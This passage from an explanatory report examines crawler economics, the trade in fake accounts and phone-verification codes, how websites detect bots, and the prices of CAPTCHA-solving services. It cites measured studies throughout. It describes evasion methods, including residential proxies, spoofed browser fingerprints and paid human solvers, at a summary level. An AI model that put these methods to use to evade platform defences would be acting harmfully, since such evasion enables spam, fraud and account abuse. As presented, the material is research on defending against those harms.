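Publishers argue that AI companies have broken an old bargain, in which search engines could copy pages for free because they sent back readers who saw advertisements or bought subscriptions. Conroy cites a 2025 Pew study of Google searches, which found that when an AI summary appeared, people clicked an ordinary result 8% of the time, about half as often as without a summary, and a link inside the summary only 1% of the time. Publishers then pay to serve the crawlers and get few visitors in return.

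Sites that block crawlers can also lose traffic. PPC Land describes research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. Google's main crawler serves both search and AI training, so blocking it risks removing a site from search results. Publishers who want to refuse training but stay in search have little bargaining power against Google.

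Cloudflare launched Pay Per Crawl in July 2025 to help publishers earn more from crawling. A site's owner sets a price, and Cloudflare turns away crawlers that don't agree to pay it. This works better than robots.txt because Cloudflare sits between the crawler and the site and can refuse requests. However, the number of crawls is a poor measure of value, since an AI service may fetch a page once and use it in thousands of answers. In July 2026 Cloudflare began changing the scheme to Pay Per Use, which pays publishers when their work appears in an answer. Its first partners are two small AI search companies, Ceramic.ai and You.com. Conroy calls it an experiment and gives no figures for what publishers have earned.

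Large sites can negotiate payment for their content. Google reportedly pays Reddit about $60 million a year. A volunteer-run forum gets no comparable offer, even if crawlers cause it more trouble.

Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has also blocked training crawlers and AI agents by default from pages with advertisements on newly added sites, unless the site's owner changes the setting.

One argument for open access is that people other than AI firms also need to crawl the web. Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, objects that companies are charging AI firms for access and locking out everyone else in the process. Google grew by copying other people's pages without asking. If every site charged a tenth of a cent per page, a new search engine would have to pay $1 million to collect a billion pages once, before it had any users, and much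 more to keep them current. Google could afford the fee, and many sites would waive it to stay in Google's results.

Archives and academic researchers earn nothing from most of the pages they copy, so even a small charge can make a large collection unaffordable. A rule that blocks all bots also blocks archives, which might hold the only copy of a page after its site closes.

The publishers' complaint about cost is convincing, particularly for sites like Read the Docs that give their work away. But a fee on every crawler seems a poor remedy, because it falls hardest on those with the least money. Charging for commercial use in AI answers, while letting identified archives and researchers crawl slowly for free, would do less damage. Cloudflare is also testing a signal that tells crawlers when a page hasn't changed so they can skip it, which could remove some of the load without anyone paying.

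## How are fake accounts made and sold, and how many are there?

Some pages are visible only after logging in, so hiQ's contractors used fake accounts on LinkedIn. Spammers and political campaigners also need fake accounts, often thousands of them, and account merchants sell them ready-made.

### What a fake account needs

Besides proxies, solved CAPTCHAs and often a phone number, a fake account usually needs an email address. Merchants can buy that too, so fake accounts on one service help them create fake accounts on others. In 2013, for example, a merchant could pay half a cent for a Hotmail address and use it to confirm a Twitter account that sold for four cents.

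The account also needs a plausible history. Services close new accounts on weak evidence of misbehaviour but want stronger evidence before closing an old one, because it is more likely to belong to a real customer. Merchants so open accounts and leave them unused for months. Some add a photo and a biography, and a language model can now write the posts. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a shop that sells new TikTok accounts alongside accounts that have passed an identity check or already have 1,000 followers. Another shop charges up to €300 for a Google advertising account that Google is likely to trust.

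When a service requires a phone number, the number is often the most expensive part of making a fake account. A SIM farm uses devices that hold hundreds or thousands of SIM cards and forward the text messages they receive. A phone farm uses real handsets, often mounted on racks, so that each account appears to belong to someone with an ordinary phone. Some sellers of verification codes use other people's phones instead. Trend Micro's *SMS PVA Services' Use of Infected Android Phones Reveals Flaws* describes services that received codes on Android phones infected with malware.

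### Buying 121,000 Twitter accounts

The most detailed study of this trade is *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (Thomas, McCoy and colleagues, 2013). With Twitter's permission, the researchers bought 121,027 accounts from 27 merchants over the ten months ending in April 2013. They paid just under $5,000, according to SC Magazine's *Twitter accounts created to spread spam malware are easy to create*, which works out to about four cents per account.

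The accounts were easy to buy. Ten of the merchants had their own websites, and the others advertised on forums or freelance job sites. The merchants delivered 70% of orders within a day, and their prices barely changed during the study. Eight merchants supplied duplicate accounts, including one who tried to sell the same 1,000 accounts three times, and 6% of the accounts later showed signs of having been resold.

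Thomas and colleagues estimated that the best-equipped merchant had about 22,000 IP addresses available on a single day. Merchants kept accounts for a median of 31 days before selling them, and one sold accounts that were almost a year old. Twitter mainly looked for spamming, so it had little to detect in an account that had never posted. It caught only 8% of the purchased accounts that stayed unused.

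The researchers then used their purchases to find the merchants' other accounts. Merchants created accounts with software, which left regularities. One merchant's usernames were the account's display name followed by a number, such as WendyHunt5 and KristinaLevy6. Another merchant's program completed the sign-up form within a second. The researchers turned these regularities into a pattern for each merchant, compared the patterns with every account registered on Twitter in the previous year, and found several million matches.

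The researchers checked 4,800 flagged accounts by hand and estimated that 99.99% of the accounts the method flagged were fake (its precision). The method flagged 95% of fake accounts (its recall).

The appeals Twitter received after suspending the accounts supported the precision figure. Twitter received reinstatement requests for only 0.08% of the accounts and judged 93% of those requests to be fraudulent too, though this check would miss anyone who was wrongly suspended and didn't appeal. The recall figure is weaker evidence, because the researchers measured it on the same purchases they had used to build the patterns. It also covers only these 27 merchants, who in a typical month had registered 10–20% of the accounts that Twitter later suspended for spam.

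### The merchants recover

Right after the suspensions, the researchers placed new orders with the ten merchants they thought had the largest stocks. Of the 14,067 accounts they received, 90% were already suspended. One merchant complained that "all of the stock got suspended" and said other sellers had the same problem. Two weeks later, the researchers bought another 6,879 accounts, and 54% were already suspended when they arrived.

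Asking prices had not noticeably changed, but working accounts had become cheaper. When only one in ten accounts worked, a buyer paying four cents per account spent 40 cents for each working one. Two weeks later, a working account cost about nine cents, or less if the merchant replaced dead accounts, as merchants usually promised to do.

Twitter had destroyed the merchants' stock of accounts, but they still had the software, email suppliers and thousands of Internet addresses they needed to make more. The financial loss was small, since a million accounts at four cents each would have sold for only $40,000. Thomas and colleagues estimated that the merchants sold between $127,000 and $459,000 worth of Twitter accounts in a year, while large spam operations earned tens of millions.

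Still, more than half of the accounts were failing two weeks later. The researchers stopped measuring then, so the study can't show whether the market fully recovered. They concluded that Twitter should run this kind of detection at sign-up, before merchants can stock the accounts. That is harder than searching old records once, because merchants can change their software when they see new accounts failing. Several seem to have changed it twice during the study anyway. But buying test accounts is a cheap way to keep up with these changes, and two purchases were enough to learn the pattern in some merchants' accounts.

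### What phone verification adds

Phone verification raised the price of an account more than email confirmation did. Twitter didn't require a phone number at the time, but some of the same merchants also sold Facebook accounts, charging about 10 cents for one without a verified phone number and 45 cents to $1.50 for one with it. Confirming an email address raised the average price of a Twitter account from 3 cents to 4.7 cents.

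Google's phone verification became less effective when merchants found a way to get Internet phone numbers for almost nothing. *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, 2014) reported that the price of some phone-verified Google accounts fell 30–40% within months. Google restricted those numbers in January, and the price went back up. Accounts verified through the most abused phone company fell from 80% to 12% of the accounts the researchers bought.

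Google couldn't simply refuse that company's numbers, since about 41% of the accounts that used them were legitimate. At the other phone companies high on the list, at least 91% of accounts were legitimate. The researchers found that merchants typically had access to a number for less than an hour, compared with a month for legitimate users. A service that sends a second code a few weeks later should catch many purchased accounts, though it would inconvenience people who have changed their number.

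The best current prices come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which collects the prices that large vendors of verification codes publish. These are prices for receiving one code, so they leave out the email address and everything else an account needs. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives these worldwide averages:

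| Service | Average price of one code |
|---|---|
| Meta, Grindr, Shopify | $0.08 |
| X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Amazon | $0.12 |
| Telegram | $0.89 |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 |

The average price also depends on the phone number's country. In the year to July 2025, it was $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices to expensive SIM cards and photo ID requirements. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology* gives a typical price of about 50 cents, well above the averages for the biggest social networks, so a single price means little without the service and country.

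The high price of Japanese phone numbers does little to protect Japanese Facebook users from fake accounts, because a buyer can register an account with a Russian number and few people will notice. On WhatsApp and Telegram, other users can see which country a number comes from, so an operator who wants to look local has to buy a local number. This may explain why codes for the two apps became 15% and 12% more expensive in the month before national elections, while prices for Facebook and Instagram codes showed no such link. The Cambridge team suspects influence operations, which would fit the price rises, but the price data don't identify the buyers.

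Cheap verification codes often fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, codes from one large vendor worked 21% of the time and codes from another more than 90%. At 8 cents a code, a verified account would cost 38 cents from the first vendor, unless it refunds failed codes, and 9 cents from the second. The researchers attribute much of the difference to whether vendors use virtual numbers, which platforms can often recognise, or physical SIM cards, which look like any other customer's.

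Phone verification doesn't seem to have become a bigger obstacle since 2013. Vendors that year advertised bulk codes at 10 to 15 cents each, and a code for most large platforms costs about the same now, even without adjusting for inflation. How much that price deters an operator depends mostly on how long the account survives. If a spammer sends 1,000 messages from an account before losing it, a ten-cent code adds $100 per million messages, not much more than the $80 that botnet owners charged to deliver a million emails in 2008. If the platform closes the account after ten messages, the same code adds $10,000 per million.

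Governments have started to restrict the supply of phone numbers. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025, the first in Europe. Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, and vendors had stopped offering Russian numbers by September 2025, though they kept selling numbers from other countries.

Identity checks on SIM cards also depend on the people who carry them out. The Pioneer's *Ahmedabad 'boss scam' probe uncovers 4,500 SIM cards, links to China, Pakistan* (2026) reports the arrest of a former phone-company sales agent in India. Police say the agent used customers' fingerprints to activate extra SIM cards in their names. The network allegedly used about 4,500 cards and sold 21,000 codes for roughly 100 rupees (about a dollar) each, which is close to the Cambridge average for WhatsApp. Those sales would total about 2.1 million rupees over four or five years, compared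 with 15 million rupees taken in a single fraud linked to the network.

### Billions of removals

Facebook removes far more fake accounts than are active on it at any one time. The table combines Meta's previous report with its *Report March 2026* (2026), which the company submitted under a European code on disinformation.

| Quarter of 2025 | Fake accounts removed | Estimated share still active |
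|---|---|---|
| First | 1 billion | 3% of monthly users |
| Second | 687 million | 4% of monthly users |
| Third | 692 million | 4% of daily users |
| Fourth | 1.1 billion | 5% of daily users |

Facebook has more than two billion daily users, so 5% is at least 100 million accounts. At the fourth quarter's pace, Meta removed that many in just over a week. Most of the removed accounts probably never did much, since Meta detects many within minutes of their creation. The 5% are accounts that got through those first checks. The table can't show whether the share really rose, because Meta switched from monthly to daily users mid-year.

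Meta (2026) told a British parliamentary committee that it had found 99.9% of the accounts it removed in the fourth quarter before any user reported them. This percentage covers only accounts Meta removed, so it cannot be used to estimate how many it missed.

Removals are also a poor guide to how many people are trying to make fake accounts, because Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* leaves out the millions of sign-ups that the company blocks each day. If Meta gets better at blocking, removals fall even when merchants are trying as hard as ever. PPC Land's *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds* shows that removals peaked at 6.5 billion in 2019 and again in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and were down to 2.6 billion in 2023. Better blocking may explain part of that drop.

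Meta also defines "fake" broadly, including personal profiles that people make for a business or a pet. Its estimate of active fake accounts leaves out the merchants' unused stock. In July 2026 Meta removed over 3.6 million accounts linked to fraud, most of them empty and inactive, according to Digi.no's *3,7 millioner svindelkontoer er fjernet fra Facebook og Instagram* (2026). In late 2025, Meta was removing about that many accounts every seven hours.

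Influence campaigns account for a very small share of these totals. The six covert networks in Meta's report for the first half of 2026 had about 1,450 Facebook accounts between them.

### Under 5%, or 9% to 15%?

As early as 2011, researchers estimated that at least 3% of active Twitter accounts were fraudulent. Facebook's own estimate at the time was 1.5% of its active users. Thomas and colleagues cite both figures.

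The number of fake accounts on Twitter became part of a court case in 2022, after Elon Musk agreed to buy the company for $44 billion and then tried to withdraw, arguing that it had understated the number. Twitter estimated that false or spam accounts made up less than 5% of the daily users to whom it could show advertisements. Its reviewers reached this figure by manually checking thousands of randomly chosen accounts, using private information such as phone numbers and IP addresses. Musk completed the purchase that October, before the court ruled.

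Academic estimates were higher. Onur Varol and colleagues estimated in *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017) that 9% to 15% of active English-language Twitter accounts were bots. They trained software on accounts that people had already labeled as bot or human, then used it to score millions of other accounts based on features such as when the accounts posted and whom they followed.

The two estimates can both be right because they count different things. An account that automatically posts earthquake alerts is a bot but isn't spam. If someone is paid to run ten invented profiles by hand, those accounts are fake but aren't bots. Twitter also left out accounts it had already identified as spam, which an outside researcher might still count.

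Critics think the academic figure is too high because the scoring software wrongly labels many people as bots. Most accounts belong to people, so even a small error rate can add many false bots to the total. In *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research* (2020), Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser tested Botometer, the best-known scoring tool, on 4,134 accounts already known to be human or bots. They found that it labeled some people as bots and some bots as people, did worse in German than in English, and gave the same accounts different scores over time. Florian Gallwitz and Michael Kreil later inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as malicious "social bots". They found none that fit the description, and most plainly belonged to people.

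Botometer's developers reply that many of these studies misused the tool by treating every account above some cut-off score as a bot. In *Botometer 101* (2022), they recommend comparing the scores of whole groups and checking a sample by hand. They also point out that the software misses some bots, which lowers estimates. Their defence is fair, because a researcher who knows how often the tool mistakes people for bots and how often it misses bots can correct for both errors. But those rates have to come from similar accounts in the same language and period, and Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's results suggest that rates measured on one set of accounts don't apply well to others.

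Twitter's hand review is probably the better evidence for spam because its staff could see information outsiders couldn't, although nobody outside the company could check their work. The 9% to 15% figure is better read as the share of accounts that one program classified as automated in 2017. Outside estimates have become harder to make since 2023, when X (formerly Twitter) ended free access to its data. Botometer can now only look up scores based on data from before that change.

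## How do websites tell bots from people?

Twitter's reviewers could take time to look through an account's history, but a website has to classify each visitor while the page loads. DataDome advertises a decision in under two milliseconds, according to *FP-Inconsistent*. The server starts with the information available before it sends anything back, and collects more if the visitor stays.

### Address reputation

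The server first receives the visitor's IP address. It can look up whether the address has a record of abuse, and whether it belongs to a home Internet provider or to a data centre, which few people browse from. This check takes almost no resources and catches bot operators who rent ordinary servers.

*FP-Inconsistent* examined visits bought in late 2023 from 20 sellers who promised realistic traffic. Of the 507,080 requests, 83% came from networks on public lists of suspicious hosts, while a commercial blocklist of individual IP addresses covered 16%. Blocking whole networks would have caught far more, but it would also have shut out people whose traffic passes through the same networks.

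Bot operators responded to blocklists by moving to infected computers and later to residential proxies. Even an obvious bot can avoid being blocked if it uses a trusted IP address. Fayolle and colleagues ran simple scrapers from a university, and Cloudflare's free bot protection let the scrapers through, probably because the university's addresses had a good reputation.

Addresses also help confirm that a bot belongs to the search company named in its requests, because search companies let website owners check which addresses are theirs. Li and colleagues checked 233,024 requests that their decoy sites received under the name of Google's bots, and 90.5% really came from Google.

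Reputation works badly when many people share an address. The older and still common address format allows only 4.3 billion addresses, so many Internet providers put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one. *One IP address, many users*, by Cloudflare researchers Giotsas and Fayed, reports that this is especially common in Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia, which joined the Internet after North America and Europe had taken most of the addresses. One customer's infected laptop can get the address blocked for all the others, who usually don't know they share it.

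### Request rates

A rate limit slows or blocks an IP address that sends too many requests in a given time. It stops crude attacks, but operators with many addresses can stay below it. In Li's study, 99.6% of the addresses that guessed passwords made fewer than ten attempts at a site before moving on. The busiest address made 64,211 login requests, so a limit still removes some of the heaviest traffic.

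Rate limits can also block people who share an address. Slides from the Multi-Service Networking Workshop (2025) report that shared addresses send 16 times as many requests as unshared ones. If a typical household with its own address sends 10 requests a minute, a shared address would send 160, and a limit of 100 requests a minute would block it even if nobody using it was running a bot.

Giotsas and Fayed found that Cloudflare's customers rate-limited shared IP addresses three times as often as unshared ones, although Cloudflare's software classed about the same proportion of their requests as bots (4.8% for the median shared address, compared with 4.7% for unshared addresses). The company is judging its own software, but the comparison suggests that the limits set by website owners are the problem. Owners can reduce the harm by counting requests per account or allowing more requests from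 addresses known to be shared.

### The opening message

To start an encrypted connection, the visitor's software sends the server an unencrypted message listing the encryption methods and optional features it supports. Chrome, Firefox and a short Python script all send different lists. A method called JA4 condenses each list into a short code, which the server can compare with the codes of known programs.

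A visitor's request also says which browser it comes from, and a mismatch with the visitor's other traits suggests that this claim is false. Of the 30,233 visitors to Li's decoy sites that claimed to be Chrome or Firefox, the claim was false for 86.2%. Most of these were simple programs, and changing their addresses would not have hidden that.

Jarad and Bıçakcı (2026), in *When Handshakes Tell the Truth*, trained models to recognise bots from these codes. One model caught 98% of the bots in the test data and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the other visitors. These figures probably overstate its accuracy, because the researchers labelled a record as a bad bot if its application name contained the word "bot" and also gave the model that name, which could partly reveal the label.

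This check causes little trouble for most honest users. The exceptions include people whose office network or antivirus program inspects encrypted traffic, because the inspecting software replaces the browser's opening message with its own.

Operators can get past the check by controlling a real browser, which sends a genuine message. Fayolle and colleagues recorded the same codes from Chrome whether a person or either of two common automation tools was using it. Controlling a browser costs much more per page, as the earlier scraping example showed, so some operators instead use software that copies a browser's opening message.

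### Contradictions in the browser

Once a page loads, its scripts can collect details from the browser about its screen, fonts, time zone, processor and much else. Recognising a program or device from such details is called fingerprinting. Amin Azad and colleagues analysed 15 commercial detection services in 2020 and found that they relied heavily on fingerprinting.

Common automation tools set a standard browser property that shows any website a program is in control. *Detecting Bot Detection* (Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann, 2026) found that 34% of 7,944 popular websites checked this property, and 46% looked for at least one trace of automation. Many sites still look for traces of tools that nobody maintains any more.

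Operators respond by changing what the browser reports, but keeping many invented details consistent is hard. In the traffic bought for *FP-Inconsistent*, visitors claiming to use iPhones reported 83 different screen sizes, although real iPhones had only 12. One seller promised European visitors, and nearly all of the IP addresses were in Europe, but only 56% of the browsers reported a matching time zone.

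The researchers ran two commercial detectors on this traffic. DataDome caught 55% of the requests and BotD caught 47%. Adding rules based on contradictions raised the figures to 77% and 71%.

The companies advertised accuracy of 99% and 99.5%. Those claims could still be true, because accuracy covers all traffic and the researchers tested only bots designed to escape detection. If such bots made up 2% of a site's traffic, a detector that missed 45% of them and classified everything else correctly would be 99.1% accurate. Overall accuracy is therefore of little use to a buyer worried about determined attackers.

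Privacy tools can trigger the same rules because they change what a browser reports. Tor Browser hides its users' location by relaying their traffic. The rules flagged every request from it because the time zone it reported didn't match the location of the IP address. They also flagged some requests from Brave, which changes a few properties to prevent tracking. Safari and two popular ad blockers caused no false alarms. Tor has few users, but some of them depend on it to avoid surveillance. Collecting more properties would catch more bots but make everyone easier to track.

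### Behaviour during the visit

A site can also track how visitors type and move the mouse, which pages they open, and how quickly they open them. Someone buying shoes usually looks at a few pairs first, while a bot that reserves stock may go straight to the basket hundreds of times. But Pogorelec notes that an AI assistant checking its owner's order can at first look like a bot trying to break into the account.

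A scraper that copies one page may leave before the site has much behavior to judge. Requests sent through a phone app's data interface may never run the scripts that record mouse movements.

The evidence for mouse and typing analysis is also thin. Jarad and Bıçakcı found no published test of it on real-world bot traffic. Most studies use bots that the researchers built or set up themselves. Bot operators also now have software that generates realistic movements.

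Such a system may misclassify people who use assistive technology as bots. A blind person using a screen reader may never move the mouse, and someone who dictates text may fill in a long field at once. None of these studies measured how often detectors make this mistake, so the size of the harm is unclear. A site can reduce the risk by never classifying a visitor as a bot based only on a lack of mouse movement.

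### From signals to a score

Each signal is weak evidence, so detection services combine them. Suppose data-centre addresses are 20 times as common among bots as among people, and a time zone that doesn't match the address is 10 times as common. If the two signals were independent, the combination would be 200 times as common among bots.

These signals often aren't independent. A traveller using a VPN, which routes traffic through another company's servers, may have both a data-centre address and the wrong time zone. Multiplying the numbers for those two signals would count the VPN twice. Commercial services usually train a model on past traffic, and the model can learn some of these overlaps. Cloudflare's model gives every request a bot score, and the company's customers write rules that use the score.

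Combining detectors can help because they miss different bots. One traffic seller in *FP-Inconsistent* got 72% of its requests past DataDome but only 5% past BotD. Another got everything past BotD but only 11% past DataDome.

The owner then chooses a threshold above which the site acts. A lower threshold catches more bots and blocks more people. Let q be the probability that a visitor is a bot, L the loss from letting a bot in, and H the loss from turning a person away. Blocking pays when

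q·L > (1 − q)·H, or q > H/(H + L)

If a fraudulent payment costs a shop $95 and losing a customer costs $5, the shop should block anyone who is more than 5% likely to be a bot. A newspaper that earns one cent from a reader's visit and loses a hundredth of a cent to a scraper should block only when it is over 99% sure. Many sites show a CAPTCHA to visitors they are unsure about instead of blocking them, so a person flagged by mistake loses some time but can still get in.

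### Why the base rate matters

Converting a score into q requires the base rate, which is the share of all requests that come from bots. The table shows how a detector that catches 99% of bots and wrongly flags 1% of people would perform on 100,000 requests.

| Requests from bots | Bots flagged | People flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 39,600 | 600 | 98.5% |
| 1% | 990 | 990 | 50% |
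| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 999 | 9% |

The detector's error rates are the same in every row. When bots are rare, a small error rate still produces more false alarms than correct ones, because people far outnumber bots. In the last row, the site would turn away ten people for every bot it stopped.

If one visitor in 1,000 is a bot, catching more bots would barely improve the share of alarms that are correct. Even if a detector caught every bot, only 9.1% of its alarms would be correct if it also flagged 1% of people. Flagging only 0.01% of people, the rate DataDome advertises, would raise that share to 91%. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because a site that let everyone in would be 99.9% accurate.

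Jarad and Bıçakcı measured error rates close to those in the example. About a quarter of their test records came from bots, and 97% of the model's alarms were right. With the same error rates on a site where 1 in 1,000 requests came from a bot, about 8% of alarms would be right.

Whether an alarm is worth acting on also depends on the losses. The shop above can justify blocking a payment on an alarm that is right 9% of the time, while an alarm that is right 98.5% of the time is still slightly too unreliable for the newspaper to act on.

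The share of visits that come from bots can differ between pages of the same site and from day to day. In Langlois's data, credential stuffing made up more than twice as large a share of login attempts on the worst day as on the median day. An owner who sets one threshold for the whole site will probably block too many readers or let in too many password-testing bots.

### How many websites are protected?

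The largest recent test comes from DataDome's *State of Bot & Agent Security Report, 2026* (2026). In June 2026, the company sent ten kinds of bots to the homepages of 21,491 heavily visited websites. Of these sites, 65.3% let all ten through and 2.4% stopped all ten. Only 5.5% stopped every basic bot, although simple, undisguised bots produced 49% of the bad bot traffic DataDome sampled.

DataDome, which sells protection, tested only homepages, according to *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026). The test therefore can't support the company's description of the 65.3% as "completely unprotected". A bank may reasonably let anyone read its homepage while guarding its login page closely.

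Independent measurements suggest that DataDome's numbers are about right. For *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026), Chen, Chen and Karray visited 4,705 popular sites in October 2026 under the names of various bots. They found that 32% of the sites refused at least one of eight AI bots, which is close to the 34.7% of sites that stopped at least one of the ten bots in DataDome's test.

DataDome's *agentic threats and industry trends defining 2026 so far* (2026) reports that about 20% of roughly 700,000 sites stopped a program falsely calling itself ChatGPT. Chen and colleagues found that 21% of popular sites refused such a program, but only about 10% of less popular sites refused AI bots that fetch pages for users. DataDome's figure therefore doesn't seem too low as an estimate of how many sites have some protection.

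DataDome's claim that protection is declining is weaker. In 2024, 8.4% of sites stopped every test bot. That share dropped to 2.8% the next year and 2.4% the year after, but DataDome added harder bots to the 2026 test. Independent studies suggest that blocking has increased. Gundelach and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which 2.9% of the 10,000 most popular sites blocked a version of Chromium, the browser that Chrome is based on, running without a visible window. In their own test in early 2026, 15% of sites blocked it. They attribute 82% of all the blocks they saw to bot detection. If that proportion applies to this browser, bot detection blocked it on about 12% of sites. The studies used different lists of sites and different methods, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

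Far more sites look for bots than block them. In Gundelach's test, 46% of sites looked for signs of automation, but only about 7% blocked the other browsers. Advertising may explain part of the gap. *Analysing and strengthening OpenWPM's reliability* (2022) found detection scripts on about 16,000 websites and reported that advertisers used them most. An advertiser can use such a script to avoid paying for a bot's visit without blocking the bot.

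Whether a site blocks bots depends heavily on the company that delivers its pages. Gundelach and colleagues found that 37% of sites on Cloudflare's network blocked at least one of their test browsers, compared with 26% at Akamai and 5% at Google. Cloudflare turns on bot detection by default for its free customers, some of whom may not know which visitors their site turns away. Chen's study counted how often sites refused AI bots that fetch pages for users, and 88% of those refusals came from sites whose robots.txt file didn't ask the bots to stay away.

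These rules can put bots that identify themselves honestly at a disadvantage. When Chen and colleagues' program stopped using an AI bot's name and claimed to be Chrome, 61% of the refusals disappeared. Large companies can avoid the problem by publishing their bots' addresses. Anthropic's real page fetcher, for example, could read 77% of the pages that had refused the researchers' imitation of it. A small operator may have no comparable way to prove its bot's identity.

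## Do CAPTCHAs and proof of work make abuse too expensive?

A website that can't tell whether a visitor is a person or a bot can set a task before letting them in. A CAPTCHA takes the visitor's attention, while proof of work takes their computer's processing power. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), a paper on identifying AI agents, describes both as forms of admission control.

### From a test to a price

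Luis von Ahn and colleagues introduced the term CAPTCHA in 2000. It is usually defined as a test that people find easy and that a computer can create and grade but not solve. For most of the next decade, CAPTCHAs used distorted letters that people could read but software could not.

By this definition, a CAPTCHA fails once somebody writes software that passes it. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) argued for treating a CAPTCHA as a price instead. An attacker can always pay a person to solve the puzzle, so a CAPTCHA prevents abuse only if a solution costs more than the attacker expects to gain from it. The CAPTCHA raises c, the cost of an attempt, in the profit condition.

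Software was a poor substitute for paid workers at the time. Motoyama's team tested a program written to beat reCAPTCHA, a widely used puzzle service. It solved 30% of the puzzles from early 2008 and 18% of those from late 2009, while people solved 75–90%. reCAPTCHA changed its puzzles again within six weeks of the first public report about the program.

A website can switch to a new puzzle cheaply, but the attacker then has to write a new program. The researchers estimated that a program that cost $10,000 to write and solved 30% of puzzles would need more than 65 million attempts before it became cheaper than paying workers 50 cents per thousand solutions. The owner of one CAPTCHA-solving service had tried software and called it "a big waste of time."

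### Buying solutions

Between September 2009 and February 2010, Motoyama's team sent CAPTCHAs from 26 sources to eight solver services, which passed them to paid workers. The services charged $1 to $20 per thousand puzzles. The median answer took 14 seconds, and three quarters arrived within 20. At seven of the services, 86–89% of the answers were right, and customers didn't have to pay for wrong ones. The largest service solved 27 to 41 puzzles a second without reaching its limit.

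More expensive services weren't necessarily faster. The $20 service had a median time of 9.4 seconds, compared with 9.6 seconds for one that charged at most $2. Some expensive services got their customers through deals with the makers of spamming software.

The researchers also signed up as workers. One business paid 50 to 75 cents per thousand solutions and another paid $1, while job advertisements in 2007 had offered as much as $10. To find out where the workers lived, the researchers sent them puzzles that asked for the current time. Of the 1,583 usable answers, 78% matched the time zone used in China.

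One business published the earnings of its 100 best-paid workers, who averaged $106 in December 2009. The next month, after the business cut their bonuses, the average was $47. Krebs on Security (2012) calculated that someone who solved six puzzles a minute for eight hours would earn at most $2.88 a day.

The price to customers has changed little since then. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) lists seven services that charge between $0.10 and $5.00 per thousand CAPTCHAs, depending on the service and the puzzle. All seven have a starting price of $2 or less. One service that charged $1 in the 2010 study now charges $2 to $5, but today's puzzles are more complicated.

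Ousat and colleagues found that the services got past visible puzzles every time, but succeeded only 23% of the time on average against reCAPTCHA v3, which scores visitors without showing them a puzzle. At $2 per thousand attempts and that success rate, a thousand successes would cost about $8.70, or less than a cent each.

### What $2 per thousand stops

Suppose a website adds a CAPTCHA to its comment form and its login page, and solutions cost $2 per thousand. An operator who makes 100,000 attempts on either page must spend an extra $200.

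A spammer uses the comment form to advertise an online pharmacy. If the comments generate as many sales per message as the Storm botnet's emails did, 100,000 of them will earn about 40 cents in commission. Paying for the CAPTCHAs would take about 500 times as many sales, so this kind of spam stops.

On the login page, another operator tries stolen passwords. In the earlier credential-stuffing example, 100,000 attempts cost $300 and opened 260 accounts, which sold for $845 in total. The CAPTCHA cuts the profit from $545 to $345. If an older password list opened only 100 accounts, the same CAPTCHA would turn a $25 profit into a $175 loss.

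As with phone codes, whether a CAPTCHA makes abuse too expensive also depends on how long the account survives. A spammer who buys a 0.2-cent solution to open a free email account recovers that cost after about 500 messages at Storm's conversion rate. Motoyama and colleagues estimated about 100 messages, because they assumed a price of 0.1 cents per solution and counted the full sale price instead of the spammer's commission.

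They recommend adding more expensive checks, such as phone confirmation, just as an account reaches this break-even point. Until then the CAPTCHA keeps the account unprofitable, and most legitimate users never face the second check.

### What customers use solver services for

Many newer CAPTCHAs track the visitor's behaviour in the browser, so a solver service has to send its worker the address of the page the customer wants to get past, not just a picture. Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues, in *C-FRAME*, used these addresses to identify the websites customers were targeting.

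The researchers ran four worker accounts at two solver services for 92 days between March and August 2023. Their software altered each job to stop the puzzle from loading, so they never solved a CAPTCHA for an attacker. They recorded 425,257 jobs aimed at 1,417 sites, then spent more than 200 hours working out what the customers wanted. The table shows some of the main purposes.

| Apparent purpose | Jobs |
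|---|---|
| Creating or running social media accounts | 276,809 |
| Creating or running game accounts | 30,153 |
| Downloading pirated files | 24,652 |
| Exploiting free trials and other offers | 11,345 |
| Creating or running dating accounts | 10,395 |
| Creating or running email accounts | 9,533 |
| Copying government records | 7,064 |
| Claiming Amazon delivery shifts | 6,739 |
| Inflating audiences for music and video | 5,272 |
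| Buying event tickets | 1,632 |
| Identity fraud, including credential stuffing | 845 |

Twitter accounted for more than half the jobs, mostly attempts to create accounts. The paper gives the Twitter total as 222,679 (52% of all jobs) in one place and 255,480 (60%) in another. The low figure for identity fraud leaves out some attempts to get into people's accounts, because the researchers counted automated PlayStation logins under games.

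About 90 requests for Taylor Swift tickets in Brazil arrived just as sales opened, and requests to claim money from a Google lawsuit settlement came shortly before the deadline. Other customers wanted appointments for Spanish visas or British driving tests, which they could use or resell.

The study can't show how many of these attempts succeeded, since a website may still have blocked a visitor who passed the CAPTCHA. It also misses any abuse that CAPTCHAs had already made unprofitable, because those operators had no reason to buy solutions. The table therefore shows what people still thought was worth doing at $1 to $4 per thousand solutions, the price range Nguyen and colleagues found.

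### The cost to people

CAPTCHAs take up legitimate visitors' time. Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 paid online participants solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs for *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*. The table compares the participants' results with the best figures the researchers found for software.

| Puzzle | People: average time | People: accuracy | Software: time | Software: accuracy |
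|---|---|---|---|---|
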